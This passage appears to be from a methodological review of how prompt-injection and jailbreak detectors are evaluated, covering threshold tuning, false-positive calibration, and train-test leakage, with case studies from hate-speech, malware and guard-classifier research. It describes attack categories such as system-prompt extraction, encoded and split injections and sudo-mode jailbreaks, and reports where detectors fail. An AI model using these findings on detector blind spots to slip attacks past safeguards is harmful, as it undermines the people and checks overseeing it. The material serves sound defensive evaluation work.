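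A threshold fixed in advance may suit the detector badly, but the low score reported is then a fair measure of its performance at that threshold. When Levis and colleagues used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, the average error was at most 0.8 points at any sample size.

Tuning on validation data usually gives a better threshold and is just as fair, because the search fits the noise of the validation set, not the test set. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) chooses each model's threshold on validation data and keeps it for every later test. The choice can still be unstable. In Goehausen and Sousa's cross-validation, the thresholds chosen on the five folds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. They call this tight clustering, which describes the F1 values better than the thresholds. An operator would notice the difference in thresholds, because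 a lower threshold produces more false alarms even where F1 is flat.

They say in one passage that they chose their final threshold on the out-of-fold predictions, which are also the predictions they score, and in another that they chose it on inner validation data. Pooled tuning matters little on a large test set, so with 12,111 prompts and a single threshold, either method should give almost the same result.

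Tuning a separate threshold on each dataset is worse for two reasons. First, each threshold is chosen using fewer prompts. Under the n^(−2/3) rule, splitting a test set into 16 equal datasets and tuning on each makes the inflation about six times as large. Second, an operator could match the resulting scores only by knowing which benchmark each incoming prompt belongs to. Even with unlimited data, these scores would usually be higher than any single threshold could achieve. The same problem affects Qwen3Guard's scores, which use the better mode for each benchmark.

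When Goehausen and Sousa compare their detector with a competitor, they reset their detector's threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's published false-positive rate, using the same prompts that they then score. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates their F1, and they do not claim a win when the competitor's score falls within their confidence interval.

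Some of the gain from tuning can be real. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, compared two thresholds for the same model on three datasets. The first threshold flagged as many items as there were anomalies in the test set, and the second maximised F1 on the test set. The second raised F1 from 0.867 to 0.888, from 0.781 to 0.803 and from 0.940 to 0.971. The largest gain came on a test set of more than 10,000 items, where there is very little noise to fit, so the second threshold must have been better for F1. A validation set with the same mix of items would have led to nearly the same threshold.

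Choosing the threshold that flags as many test items as there are anomalies also uses the test labels. The numbers of false positives and false negatives are then equal, so precision, recall and F1 all have the same value. If a paper reports identical values for all three, its threshold was probably chosen this way.

Tuning on the test data is reasonable when the aim is to show that a detector fails, because it gives the detector its best chance. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) sets each threshold for 1% false alarms on the same harmless data used for the evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors. One of them still catches only 2.1% of the attacks in a benchmark for AI agents. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the detectors they trained and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of difficult harmless prompts from public sources.

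### Why AUROC escapes the bias, and what it hides

AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold, so choosing the threshold on the test data cannot inflate it. For a detector fixed in advance, the AUROC on a random test set is correct on average whether the set has 50 prompts or 50,000, though it is noisier with 50. In the comparison by Fourure and colleagues, AUROC differed by no more than 0.004 after moving to the F1-maximising threshold, and that difference comes from random splits.

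AUROC also does not depend on the share of attacks in the test set. Fourure and colleagues raised F1 on one dataset from 0.102 to 0.971, mostly by changing the share of anomalies, while AUROC stayed at about 0.74.

AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including ones no operator would accept, so the range below 1% gets only 1% of the weight. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything above would have an AUROC of 0.99.

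Computing AUROC separately for each dataset also hides whether a single threshold works well on all of them. A detector can rank prompts almost perfectly within each of ten datasets, and so have an excellent average AUROC, but still need a different threshold for each one.

### Low false-positive budgets

Many researchers avoid both problems by reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR, often 1%. They set the threshold using only the harmless prompts, so it does not fit the noise in the attack scores the way a threshold chosen for the best F1 does. But at a 1% FPR, the threshold depends on very few prompts. With 200 harmless calibration prompts, a 1% FPR allows two false alarms, so the third-highest score sets the threshold.

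Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed that a threshold chosen to keep the observed false positive rate (FPR) within a limit often has a true FPR above that limit. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and set a threshold on each one for an observed FPR of at most 5%. The true FPR was above 5% for about half of the thresholds, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

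They also gave an exact formula. If the threshold leaves r of n harmless prompts flagged, the chance that the true FPR exceeds α is the probability of getting at most r false alarms in n prompts when the true rate is exactly α:

P(true FPR > α) = Σ C(n, i) α^i (1 − α)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to r

It assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one source and that no scores are tied. For a 1% budget it gives the last two columns below. The third column is the ordinary 95% binomial interval for the true rate when the threshold was fixed beforehand:

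| Harmless prompts | False alarms at 1% | 95% interval, fixed threshold | Chance that a threshold tuned to 1% exceeds 1% | False alarms allowed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 3.6% | 68% | Not achievable |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 65% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 58% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 53% | 83 |

With 200 harmless prompts, the tuned threshold's true FPR averages 1.5% and has a 24% chance of exceeding 2%. Even setting the threshold at the highest harmless score doesn't give 95% confidence that the true FPR is below 1%, because a threshold with a true FPR of exactly 1% has a 13% chance of producing no false positives on 200 harmless prompts.

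Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate (FPR) is below 1% takes at least 299 prompts (log 0.05 / log 0.99, rounded up) with no false alarms, because a detector with a true FPR of 1% would produce none in that many prompts about 5% of the time. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no false alarms. Near-copies provide less evidence than independent prompts, so 300 prompts built from 30 templates would support a much weaker claim.

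A small error in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. When Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of the suffix attacks at a threshold that flagged 27 of 500 harmless prompts. At a slightly lower threshold that flagged 38, it caught all of them. A paper could accurately report either detection rate for the same detector, provided it stated the corresponding FPR.

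### When an honest threshold fails on another source

These guarantees apply only to new prompts from the source that supplied the calibration prompts. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts from that source follow a normal distribution, and those from another source follow the same distribution shifted up by half a standard deviation. A threshold with a true FPR of 5% on the first source has an FPR of 12.6% on the second, about 2.5 times as high. A threshold with a true FPR of 1% on the first has an FPR of 3.4% on the second, about 3.4 times as high.

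This is distribution shift, not inflation, because the detector would still meet its budget on fresh prompts from the first source. Collecting more calibration prompts from that source would not help. The same problem can occur even without tuning. Liu ran one detector at its default threshold of 0.5, and it flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of the harmless text that software tools returned to AI agents.

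The size and the source of the calibration data can both raise the false-positive rate at the same time, and calculating the effect of sample size helps to separate them. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that with 200 calibration prompts and a 5% false-positive budget, chance alone could plausibly produce a measured rate of up to about 9%. Most of the rates they measured on real users' prompts were higher. When they recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of real users' prompts, the false-positive rate was lower than with the curated prompts, so the high rates were caused by the source of the calibration data, not its size.

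## Corrected re-analyses of hate-speech and malware detectors

A larger test set reduces the inflation from choosing the best fold or threshold, but it does not necessarily reduce the inflation from leakage, and no general formula predicts how large that inflation will be. Some of the clearest measurements come from older detectors of hate speech and Android malware, where researchers corrected an error in a published evaluation and scored the same kind of detector again.

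### Hate speech: two errors made before the split

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) set out to test two leading detectors of hateful tweets on new datasets. Badjatiya and colleagues had built one and Agrawal and Awekar had built the other, and both teams had published F1 scores of 0.93 or more. The detectors' code showed that both evaluations had leaked test data into training.

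Both teams had used a public collection of about 16,000 tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither, of which 14,949 were still available. Arango and colleagues first reproduced the published scores, then corrected each procedure and repeated it with all other settings unchanged. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes:

| Detector | Error | With the error | Corrected |
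|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues | Features learned from the whole dataset | 0.931 | 0.731 |
| Agrawal and Awekar | Hateful tweets copied before the split | 0.945 | 0.796 |

Badjatiya and colleagues built a detector with two stages. A neural network trained on the labelled tweets learned a list of numbers for each word, and a second model classified each tweet from the average of its words' numbers. They cross-validated only the second stage. The first had already trained on every tweet and its label, including those in the test fold, so a test tweet's features partly encoded its label. Correcting this lowered scores most on the rarer classes. Recall on sexist tweets fell from 87.5% to 47.8%, while F1 on harmless tweets fell only from 0.961 to 0.881.

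Agrawal and Awekar oversampled the hateful tweets, including each one three times to balance the classes. Oversampling is legitimate within the training data, but they did it before the split, which put copies of the same tweet in both the training and test sets. If 15% of the data goes to the test set, the chance that a hateful tweet there has at least one of its other two copies in the training set is 1 − 0.15², or 98%. A program that flagged only tweets it had already seen would catch 98% of the hateful test tweets with no false alarms.

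Arango and colleagues report a 38% overlap, which understates the leak. This is the share of all hateful tweets that have copies in both the training and test sets, but most of the rest have all three copies in the training set, so they don't count towards the test score.

Both runs oversample and differ only in the order of the steps, so the 15-point drop measures only the effect of the leak. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predicting which customers will leave a company, criticises other audits for confusing the effect of oversampling with the effect of oversampling too early. The corrected hate-speech scores may be slightly too low because nobody retuned the detectors after the change.

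The same error appears less obviously in medicine. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) describes it in studies of premature birth prediction that generated artificial patients from real ones. An artificial patient in the training set can closely resemble the real test patient it came from, even though no record appears twice. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* cites a replication on credit-card fraud data. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of oversampling methods, only about half of the papers state that they generated artificial examples only within the training folds.

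### Hate speech: a few prolific authors

The tweets also had a problem that no change to the code could fix. One account had written 96% of the racist tweets, with seven others writing the rest, and another account had written 44% of the sexist tweets. A random split puts tweets by the same people in both the training and test sets, so a detector can score well by learning how they write. Arango and colleagues calculate that a rule recognising only those two main accounts would have an F1 of about 0.87.

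They then put all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set, and merged the racist and sexist labels into "hateful". Badjatiya and colleagues' detector had a macro F1 of 0.439 and caught 15.4% of the hateful tweets. Agrawal and Awekar's detector had a macro F1 of 0.349 and caught 3.5%.

The fall from 0.731 to 0.439 cannot be attributed to inflation alone, because the labels changed and so did the test sets, which were between 33% and 66% hateful. A few prolific authors still dominated the hateful tweets in the training data, so a detector could learn their habits instead of what hateful tweets by different people have in common.

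To test that explanation, Arango and colleagues limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second collection. With authors still separated between training and test data, macro F1 was 0.784 and 0.758. Narrow training data therefore probably caused much of the sharp drop seen earlier. But the new figures may be too high, because every tweet from the second collection was hateful and a detector could score higher by recognising which collection a tweet came from.

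On a third dataset, which neither detector had trained on, the more varied training data raised F1 for hateful tweets from 0.211 to 0.528 for one detector and from 0.216 to 0.623 for the other. Both detectors generalised better, but labelling every tweet in that dataset hateful would give an F1 of 0.59.

Later evidence suggests that rankings of detectors on standard hate-speech datasets can also be wrong. *HateDay* (2024) tested detectors on tweets representative of one day on Twitter. Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring abusive comments, often did best, although academic detectors had beaten it on the standard datasets.

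### Malware: the future in the training set

Android malware detectors also had near-perfect published scores, with F1 as high as 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-evaluated three of them on 129,728 apps dated from 2014 to 2016. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app's code calls Android functions.

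Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Random cross-validation usually puts some members of each family in the training set, including members that appeared after the app being tested. A deployed detector has no such examples when a new family appears. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

They also changed the share of malware. MaMaDroid's best published score came from data that was 86% malware, whereas estimates of the real share among Android apps ran from 6% to 18.8%. They chose 10% as realistic and used 90% to imitate the published setting. The table gives the F1 scores of Drebin and MaMaDroid, with the F1 for flagging every app in the last column:

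| Split | Malware in training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ten-fold | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Random, ten-fold | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| By time | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| By time | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Splitting the data by time lowered Drebin's F1 by 0.33 and MaMaDroid's by 0.51 when malware made up 10% of the test set, but by only 0.04 and 0.01 when it made up 90%. A test set that was mostly malware raised the scores and hid the effect of not splitting by time, because a detector that had stopped working could still reach an F1 of about 0.95 by flagging nearly everything.

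The class ratio of the test data affects F1 most for detectors that over-flag. When Drebin was trained on 10% malware, raising the malware share of the test data from 10% to 90% increased its cross-validated F1 only from 0.91 to 0.94. When it was trained on 90% malware, the same change increased F1 from 0.56 to 0.98.

Pendlebury and colleagues also evaluated detectors using harmless apps and malware from different periods. A detector can then learn to recognise newer Android functions instead of malicious behaviour. Drebin scored 0.77 and MaMaDroid 0.65, both well above their results with matched periods.

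### How much of the malware drop was inflation

The fall from 0.91 to 0.58 reflects both leakage and real distribution shift. Pendlebury and colleagues accept random cross-validation as an estimate of how a detector would perform if malware stopped changing, provided that the class ratio is realistic and both classes cover the same period. By that standard, 0.91 is a fair estimate for unchanging malware, but it is inflated when a paper presents it as performance on future apps.

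Their retraining experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop in F1 came from distribution shift. Adding every month's apps to the training set, with correct labels, raised the average monthly F1 to 0.82 for Drebin and 0.68 for MaMaDroid. For each detector, this recovered about 70% of the difference between the random and time-ordered results. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from outdated training data, which an operator can replace by labelling new apps. Full retraining required labels for about 72,000 apps over two years, although labelling only the 1% of apps with Drebin's least confident predictions raised its F1 to 0.71.

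### Later work on the malware results

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of the original researchers, repeated the work in an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. With malware making up 10% of apps, replacing random cross-validation with a time-ordered split cut Drebin's F1 from 0.85 to 0.47 and DeepDrebin's from 0.84 to 0.36.

Two of the earlier findings did not hold up as well. In the first study, DeepDrebin had performed best over time, averaging 0.64 over two years against Drebin's 0.58. Over four years, DeepDrebin averaged 0.49 and Drebin 0.50. Taking harmless apps and malware from different periods had raised Drebin's score in the first study, but now Drebin scored 0.30 in that setting and 0.47 with matched periods, so this error can raise or lower a score.

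The decay was much weaker outside Android. Kan and colleagues found that a detector of malicious Windows programs averaged an F1 of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for malicious PDF files averaged 0.97, though over only ten weeks. The size of the Android drop therefore does not reliably predict how much other kinds of detector will decay.

Splitting by time does not make a single score reliable either. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two large Android datasets that both followed the *TESSERACT* rules, and found that detectors consistently did better on one than on the other. Scores also varied with the training year. On the harder dataset, average F1 in the year after training ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 for Drebin and from 0.42 to 0.83 for another detector, MalScan. Reporting only the best year would be like reporting only the best fold, so Chow and colleagues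 recommend giving the mean and standard deviation over all the years.

In one experiment, the harmless apps and the malware came from different groups of app markets. The malware detector Drebin had an F1 of 0.90 when the training and test data shared this arrangement. When the markets were swapped in the test data, so that malware came from the group that had supplied the harmless apps, its F1 fell to 0.08 because it had mostly learned to recognise the market. With both classes from Google Play, its F1 was 0.78, which is a better guide to how well it recognises malware there.

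### Which errors carry over to guard classifiers

When a jailbreak template is reused with hundreds of harmful requests, a detector can learn to recognize the template, much as a hate-speech detector can learn to recognize a prolific author's style. The template is probably easier to recognize, because the prompts share text and not only a writing style.

When an attack type is rare, researchers may paraphrase the examples they have to get more. Doing this before a random split causes the same leakage as oversampling before the split, because versions of one attack end up in both the training and test sets. A grouped split like Shire and Kim's prevents this.

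The source problem is harder to avoid. The attacks and most of the harmless prompts in Shire and Kim's data came from different public datasets, just as the malware and harmless apps came from different markets. Keeping versions of a prompt together does not help, because every source still supplies both training and test data.

Researchers are less likely to repeat the original error of learning features from the whole labelled dataset, because most guard classifiers and probes start from a language model that learned its features without the guard dataset's labels. The error can still return in another form if researchers use all the labelled prompts to choose a probe's layer, or to calculate the direction it measures, before cross-validating.

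The problem with class ratios applies only partly to guards. Flagging everything on a guard test set that is half attacks earns an F1 of 0.67 instead of 0.95, so a useless detector is easier to spot. But the gap between test data and real use is probably wider for guards, since attacks are likely to be rarer among prompts than malware is among Android apps.

Jailbreak detectors also get worse over time, but the measured effect is much smaller than for malware detectors. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. By comparison, Drebin missed about half of the malware over its two test years. Retraining the jailbreak detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human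 labels, cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The way Piet and colleagues built the dataset may explain part of this stability. For many of the jailbreaks, they sampled from a public website each day in proportion to users' votes, so a popular template could appear in the first month and again months later with a different harmful request. Old jailbreaks keep circulating, so this is a reasonable model of ordinary traffic, but it is less informative about new kinds of attack. The dataset also contains no machine-optimised attacks.

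## Controlled experiments on shared templates and attack types

Researchers can measure how much a detector gains from recognising jailbreak templates by comparing its scores on familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The comparison isolates leakage only if nothing else changes, but one of the largest published gaps comes from an experiment that also changed the types of attack.

### How a template reaches both sets

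Combining a few reusable templates, such as role-play stories, with a few hundred harmful requests can produce thousands of attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, put 850 different requests into one attack construction in one test of MTK.

Suppose each template appears in m prompts, and a random fifth of all prompts go to the test set. The chance that a test prompt shares its template with at least one training prompt is 1 − 0.2^(m − 1). That is 80% for two prompts per template and 99.8% for five, so a random split tests almost no new templates when each template has several prompts.

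Requests can also leak between training and test sets. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge whether a response is harmful. In its data, 16 language models answered the same questions, so one question can appear 16 times or more. The paper keeps all copies of a question in the same set, which stops a classifier from gaining by memorising questions, but the same attack techniques can still appear in both the training and test sets with different questions.

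Grouping by template requires knowing which template each prompt uses. Many datasets do not record this, but a language model can often recover it. When Piet and colleagues inserted known requests into known jailbreak templates, GPT-4o-mini separated the two correctly in 95% of cases and GPT-4o in 98%. Where the structure is less clear, researchers can group examples that look related. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) puts near-copies of a prompt into "lineage groups", and *DriftNet* (2026), which detects attacks on AI agents, groups by task template.

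### Separating new templates from new content

In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that try to make a language model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. They withheld 30% of their 83 attack templates and 30% of their 212 system prompts from training. They could then test the same trained detector on attacks with a new template, a new system prompt, both or neither.

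One detector, End20, uses the probabilities that the language model assigns to the last 20 tokens of the input. Another, Behavior, adds the sentence "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" and uses the probabilities of those words instead. Averaged over the 11 language models they tested, the AUROCs were:

| Test data | End20 | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Known templates, known system prompts | 0.974 | 0.983 |
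| Known templates, new system prompts | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| New templates, known system prompts | 0.764 | 0.973 |
| New templates, new system prompts | 0.753 | 0.966 |

New system prompts barely changed End20's AUROC, but new templates lowered it by 0.21. The drop ranged from 0.07 to 0.43 across the language models. End20 had mostly learned to recognise the wording of particular attacks, and a random split would have hidden this.

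A random split could also have led researchers to choose the wrong detector. On the smallest Gemma model, End20 scored higher than Behavior on known templates (0.998 vs. 0.978) but lower on new ones (0.744 vs. 0.958).

The new templates came from the same two collections as the known ones, so it is reasonable to call most of End20's drop inflation if the score is meant to describe attacks of this kind in general. But the size of the drop is uncertain because there are only about 25 new templates.

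Tasks can leak in the same way as templates. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) compares a random split of records of AI agents using software tools with a split in which the test tasks are new, using the same model and training procedure. The random split lets the same tasks appear in training and test data, and since each task uses particular tools, a classifier can learn to recognise the task. With features that describe the tool calls but not their content, AUROC was 0.898 on the random split and 0.640 on the new tasks.

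Features that included the content did better, scoring 0.992 on the random split and 0.891 on new tasks. The shortfall from a perfect score still grew about 14-fold, from 0.008 to 0.109. A near-perfect score on a random split is therefore a poor guide to how many errors the detector will make on new tasks.

### A 25-point gap that is mostly not leakage

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports a perfect score on one split and a poor one on another. The dataset has 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. Most prompts combine one of 12 tasks, such as summarising a text, with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction. Both malicious and harmless instructions can appear inside or after the document, so their position does not reveal the label.

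Akhi trained DeBERTa-v3 with three seeds and kept the threshold at 0.5. When the test set was a random tenth of the training pool, the model reached 100% accuracy with every seed. In that test set, 70.1% of prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

The other test set had 1,229 prompts, of which 488 were attacks of three types that Akhi had withheld from training. Obfuscated attacks hide the instruction in an encoding such as base64 or reversed text. Split attacks divide the instruction into two pieces for the language model to join. The third type, attacks in other languages, had only eight examples. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across seeds. F1 was 77.9%, slightly lower than the 79.5% that flagging every prompt would achieve.

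This gap does not measure template leakage, because two things changed at once. The second test set used new documents, attack texts and harmless instructions, which removed much of the shared wording. It also contained types of attack that the classifier had never seen. Akhi gives results by category for a repeat of the experiment, in which accuracy was 75.3%, and they make it possible to separate the two effects:

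| Test prompts | Number | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated attacks, withheld type | 300 | 245 |
| Split attacks, withheld type | 180 | 21 |
| Attacks in other languages, withheld type | 8 | 2 |
| Attacks of two known types, new texts | 323 | 0 |
| Harmless instructions inside a document, new texts | 161 | 35 |
| All other harmless prompts | 257 | 0 |

About 269 of the 303 errors, or 89%, are missed attacks of the withheld types. The other 35 or so are harmless instructions that the classifier flagged, the only errors that new wording alone could have caused. They account for 2.8 of the 24.7 points lost, so leakage explains at most about 11% of the gap. The classifier caught every attack of the two known types, although all the attack texts were new.

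Leakage matters more if the comparison covers only the kinds of prompt that were in the training data. The detector's accuracy was 95.3% on the 733 such prompts in the second test set. New wording therefore lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt by up to 4.7 points, which is a large drop for a detector with a reported accuracy of 100%.

The 70.1% overlap is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks. Most prompts in the dataset begin with the task, and the same tasks accompany malicious and harmless instructions, so recognising the opening does not reveal the label. However, the gap between the two test sets would not reveal leakage that affects both. Akhi generated all the prompts by the same procedure. The classifier caught only 22.2% of 60 attacks on a public dataset of prompts written by people.

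### What 24 extra examples taught the classifier

Akhi then moved 24 of the obfuscated and split attacks into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, and adding 120 examples instead of 24 did not raise it further. Using four times as much of the original training data did not consistently improve accuracy, and neither did using a larger version of the model. Akhi concludes that the range of attack types in the training data mattered most.

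The added examples could have reintroduced template leakage, because the obfuscated attacks combine only six opening phrases with five encodings. To check, Akhi drew the 24 examples from some of the phrases and encodings and tested on attacks that used none of them, with a similar separation for split attacks. Accuracy was 97.6% on these attacks and 97.2% on attacks that reused components from the examples. Memorised templates therefore do not explain the improvement.

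But the classifier had not learned to tell malicious encoded text from harmless encoded text. Akhi wrote 50 encoded attacks and 50 harmless encoded prompts, using encodings that were not in the dataset. The 24 examples raised the share of these attacks that the classifier caught from 23.3% to 96.0%, but lowered the share of harmless prompts it allowed from 92.0% to 9.3%. Its average accuracy on the two classes fell from 57.7% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

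The original test set could not expose this problem, because it contained no harmless encoded prompts. Grouping prompts by template would not have exposed it either. If a format appears only in attacks, a detector can score well by recognising the format, even when every template in the test set is new. To check for this, researchers need harmless test prompts in the same formats as the attacks.

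Withholding attack types also made the results depend more on the seed. All three seeds scored 100% on the random split. On the second test set, the standard deviation across seeds was 3.3 points for the main model and 10.2 and 10.9 points for two smaller versions. Reporting only the best of three seeds would raise the smaller versions' scores by about 9 points on average.

### Withholding one jailbreak type at a time

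Other researchers found that new attack types made little difference. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained BERT, a general-purpose text model, on about 1,500 jailbreaks from two collections and a larger set of ordinary prompts. Over 30 random splits, it caught an average of 98.3% of jailbreaks. They then withheld five types in turn, training on all the others each time:

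| Withheld type | What the prompt does | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Asks the model to play a character | 96% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on unrestricted access | 100% |
| Simulate jailbreaking | Asks the model to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Gives a moral reason for breaking the rules | 92% |

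The average detection rate was 96.8%, only 1.5 points below the random-split result. Hawkins and colleagues point out that superior model, sudo mode and simulate jailbreaking are all types of privilege escalation. When they withheld one, the other two stayed in the training data. Ethical appeal is the most distinctive of the five and had the lowest detection rate.

Several features of the experiment probably make the withheld types look less new than they were. Hawkins and colleagues labelled a small share of the jailbreaks by hand and the rest with classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate, so some jailbreaks of a withheld type probably stayed in the training set under another label. They also created extra versions of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. They do not say that they kept versions of the same prompt together in the random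 splits, so the 98.3% may be inflated.

The individual differences are also hard to interpret, because Hawkins and colleagues do not report random-split results for each type. Two withheld types scored above the random-split average, presumably because they are easy to detect even without training examples. Ethical appeal could be hard to detect even with them. Withholding role play, the most common type, also leaves the least training data, which may partly explain its 96%.

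The effect of withholding an attack type depends heavily on how closely it resembles the types that remain, which helps explain the contrast with Akhi's result. All five types that Hawkins and colleagues tested are English prose, and they excluded attacks made of seemingly random characters. Akhi's classifier caught 18.2% of obfuscated attacks, which look nothing like the training attacks, and 88.1% of split attacks, which it had also never seen but which still contain readable text.

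### Adding a known amount of leakage

In most datasets, nobody knows how much leakage there is or what the score would be without it. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) created leakage deliberately. They trained CodeT5+ to detect security flaws in code, using three public datasets. For each dataset, they trained one model on the training data alone and five others with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set added.

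F1 rose almost linearly with the amount of leakage. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised it by 0.08 to 0.11. A linear rise would be expected if the model memorised the leaked examples and did no better on the others.

Evertz and colleagues describe their results as illustrations, not general estimates, and the figures do not apply to guard classifiers. If 20% leakage adds 0.08 or more and the rise is roughly linear, full leakage adds at least about 0.4. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the scores without leakage cannot have been much above 0.6. Leakage can add less to the score of a detector that already classifies most prompts correctly. Evertz and colleagues also trained for ten passes over the data, which encourages memorisation, whereas Akhi used two and Shire and Kim used three.

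A simple calculation gives the largest effect that copied test prompts can have. Suppose a share L of the test prompts leaked, the detector gets all of those right, and the leak does not affect the others. If the reported accuracy is R, accuracy on the other prompts is

(R − L) / (1 − L)

For a reported accuracy of 99%, this gives:

| Share of test prompts that leaked | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
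| 20% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 70% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 80.0% |

Copies of a fifth of the test set therefore cannot explain a near-perfect score. Template leakage can be much worse because it can affect almost every test prompt. As L approaches R, the formula's lower limit on the detector's accuracy on new templates falls toward zero.

Leaked prompts do not always raise a classifier's score. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) searched their guard classifier's training data for prompts from the benchmarks they used. At least 21.3% of the prompts in one benchmark, Aegis-2.0, overlapped with the training data. Removing the 199 exact matches, about a tenth of the benchmark, changed F1 only from 0.8229 to 0.8230. If the guard had memorised those prompts and their labels, F1 should have fallen by roughly 0.02. The other overlapping prompts remained in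 the test set, so this result covers only exact copies.

Leakage can also come from the language model on which a guard classifier is built, since that model may have seen public test prompts in its original training. Evertz and colleagues tested seven language models for this by giving them the first half of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes from one of the datasets. No model completed any of them correctly or nearly correctly. This is reassuring for that dataset, but models may be more likely to have seen popular jailbreaks, which circulate much more widely than individual code changes.

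### Ways of measuring overlap

The simplest check is to search for long runs of shared words. A common rule counts a test prompt as contaminated if it shares at least one 13-gram (a sequence of 13 consecutive words) with the training set. Two prompts are unlikely to share so long a run by chance, so a match usually means one contains text copied from the other or both use the same template.

Another method compares the whole text. It represents each prompt as a set of short overlapping sequences and calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences that two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair is slow for large datasets, so researchers use MinHash to reduce each set to a short signature, then compare only prompts with similar signatures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that this can miss pairs that are similar enough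 to count as matches.

A high similarity cut-off can also miss shared templates. Suppose two jailbreaks consist of the same 150-word template followed by different 15-word requests. They share 138 of their 168 distinct 13-grams, so their similarity is 0.82, just above the common cut-off of 0.8. With a 30-word template, they share only 18 of 48, and the similarity falls to 0.38. The rule that treats any shared 13-gram as a match would catch both pairs.

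Neither method detects paraphrases reliably. *INFUSER* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its search, which uses 13-grams and a cut-off of 0.8. To find paraphrases, researchers use an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. They then find the closest training prompt to each test prompt and measure the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. *DecomposeRL* (2026) combines this method with MinHash and removes a training example if either one matches it to a test example.

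Two prompts can have a high cosine similarity because they are about the same subject, even if neither is a copy of the other, so some researchers have a language model check the matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which examines programming problems, the checker recognised at least 96% of equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of unrelated ones, but it missed 30.4% of the partly overlapping pairs from one benchmark. Jailbreaks that share a template but make different requests also overlap only partly, so a checker might miss many of those too.

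A search that compares texts within one language can miss translated copies. Oblakov and colleagues checked Russian and English translations of the same 4,417 attacks for overlap with the training data. They found that at least 27.1% of the Russian set overlapped, but found little overlap for the English set. They warn against concluding from the low English figure that the English set is independent.

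### Auditing 14 datasets

Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, used two of these methods to choose datasets for testing a probe. Narendra selected ten attack datasets and four datasets of harmless text from more than 30 public datasets. Narendra accepted a dataset only if at most 5% of its prompts shared a 13-gram with the other datasets of the same class and at most 5% had a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more to a prompt in those datasets.

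The 14 selected datasets were far below both limits. None of the ten attack collections had any matches by either measure. The highest figures were 0.07% for shared 13-grams and 0.87% for close paraphrases, the latter in Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions.

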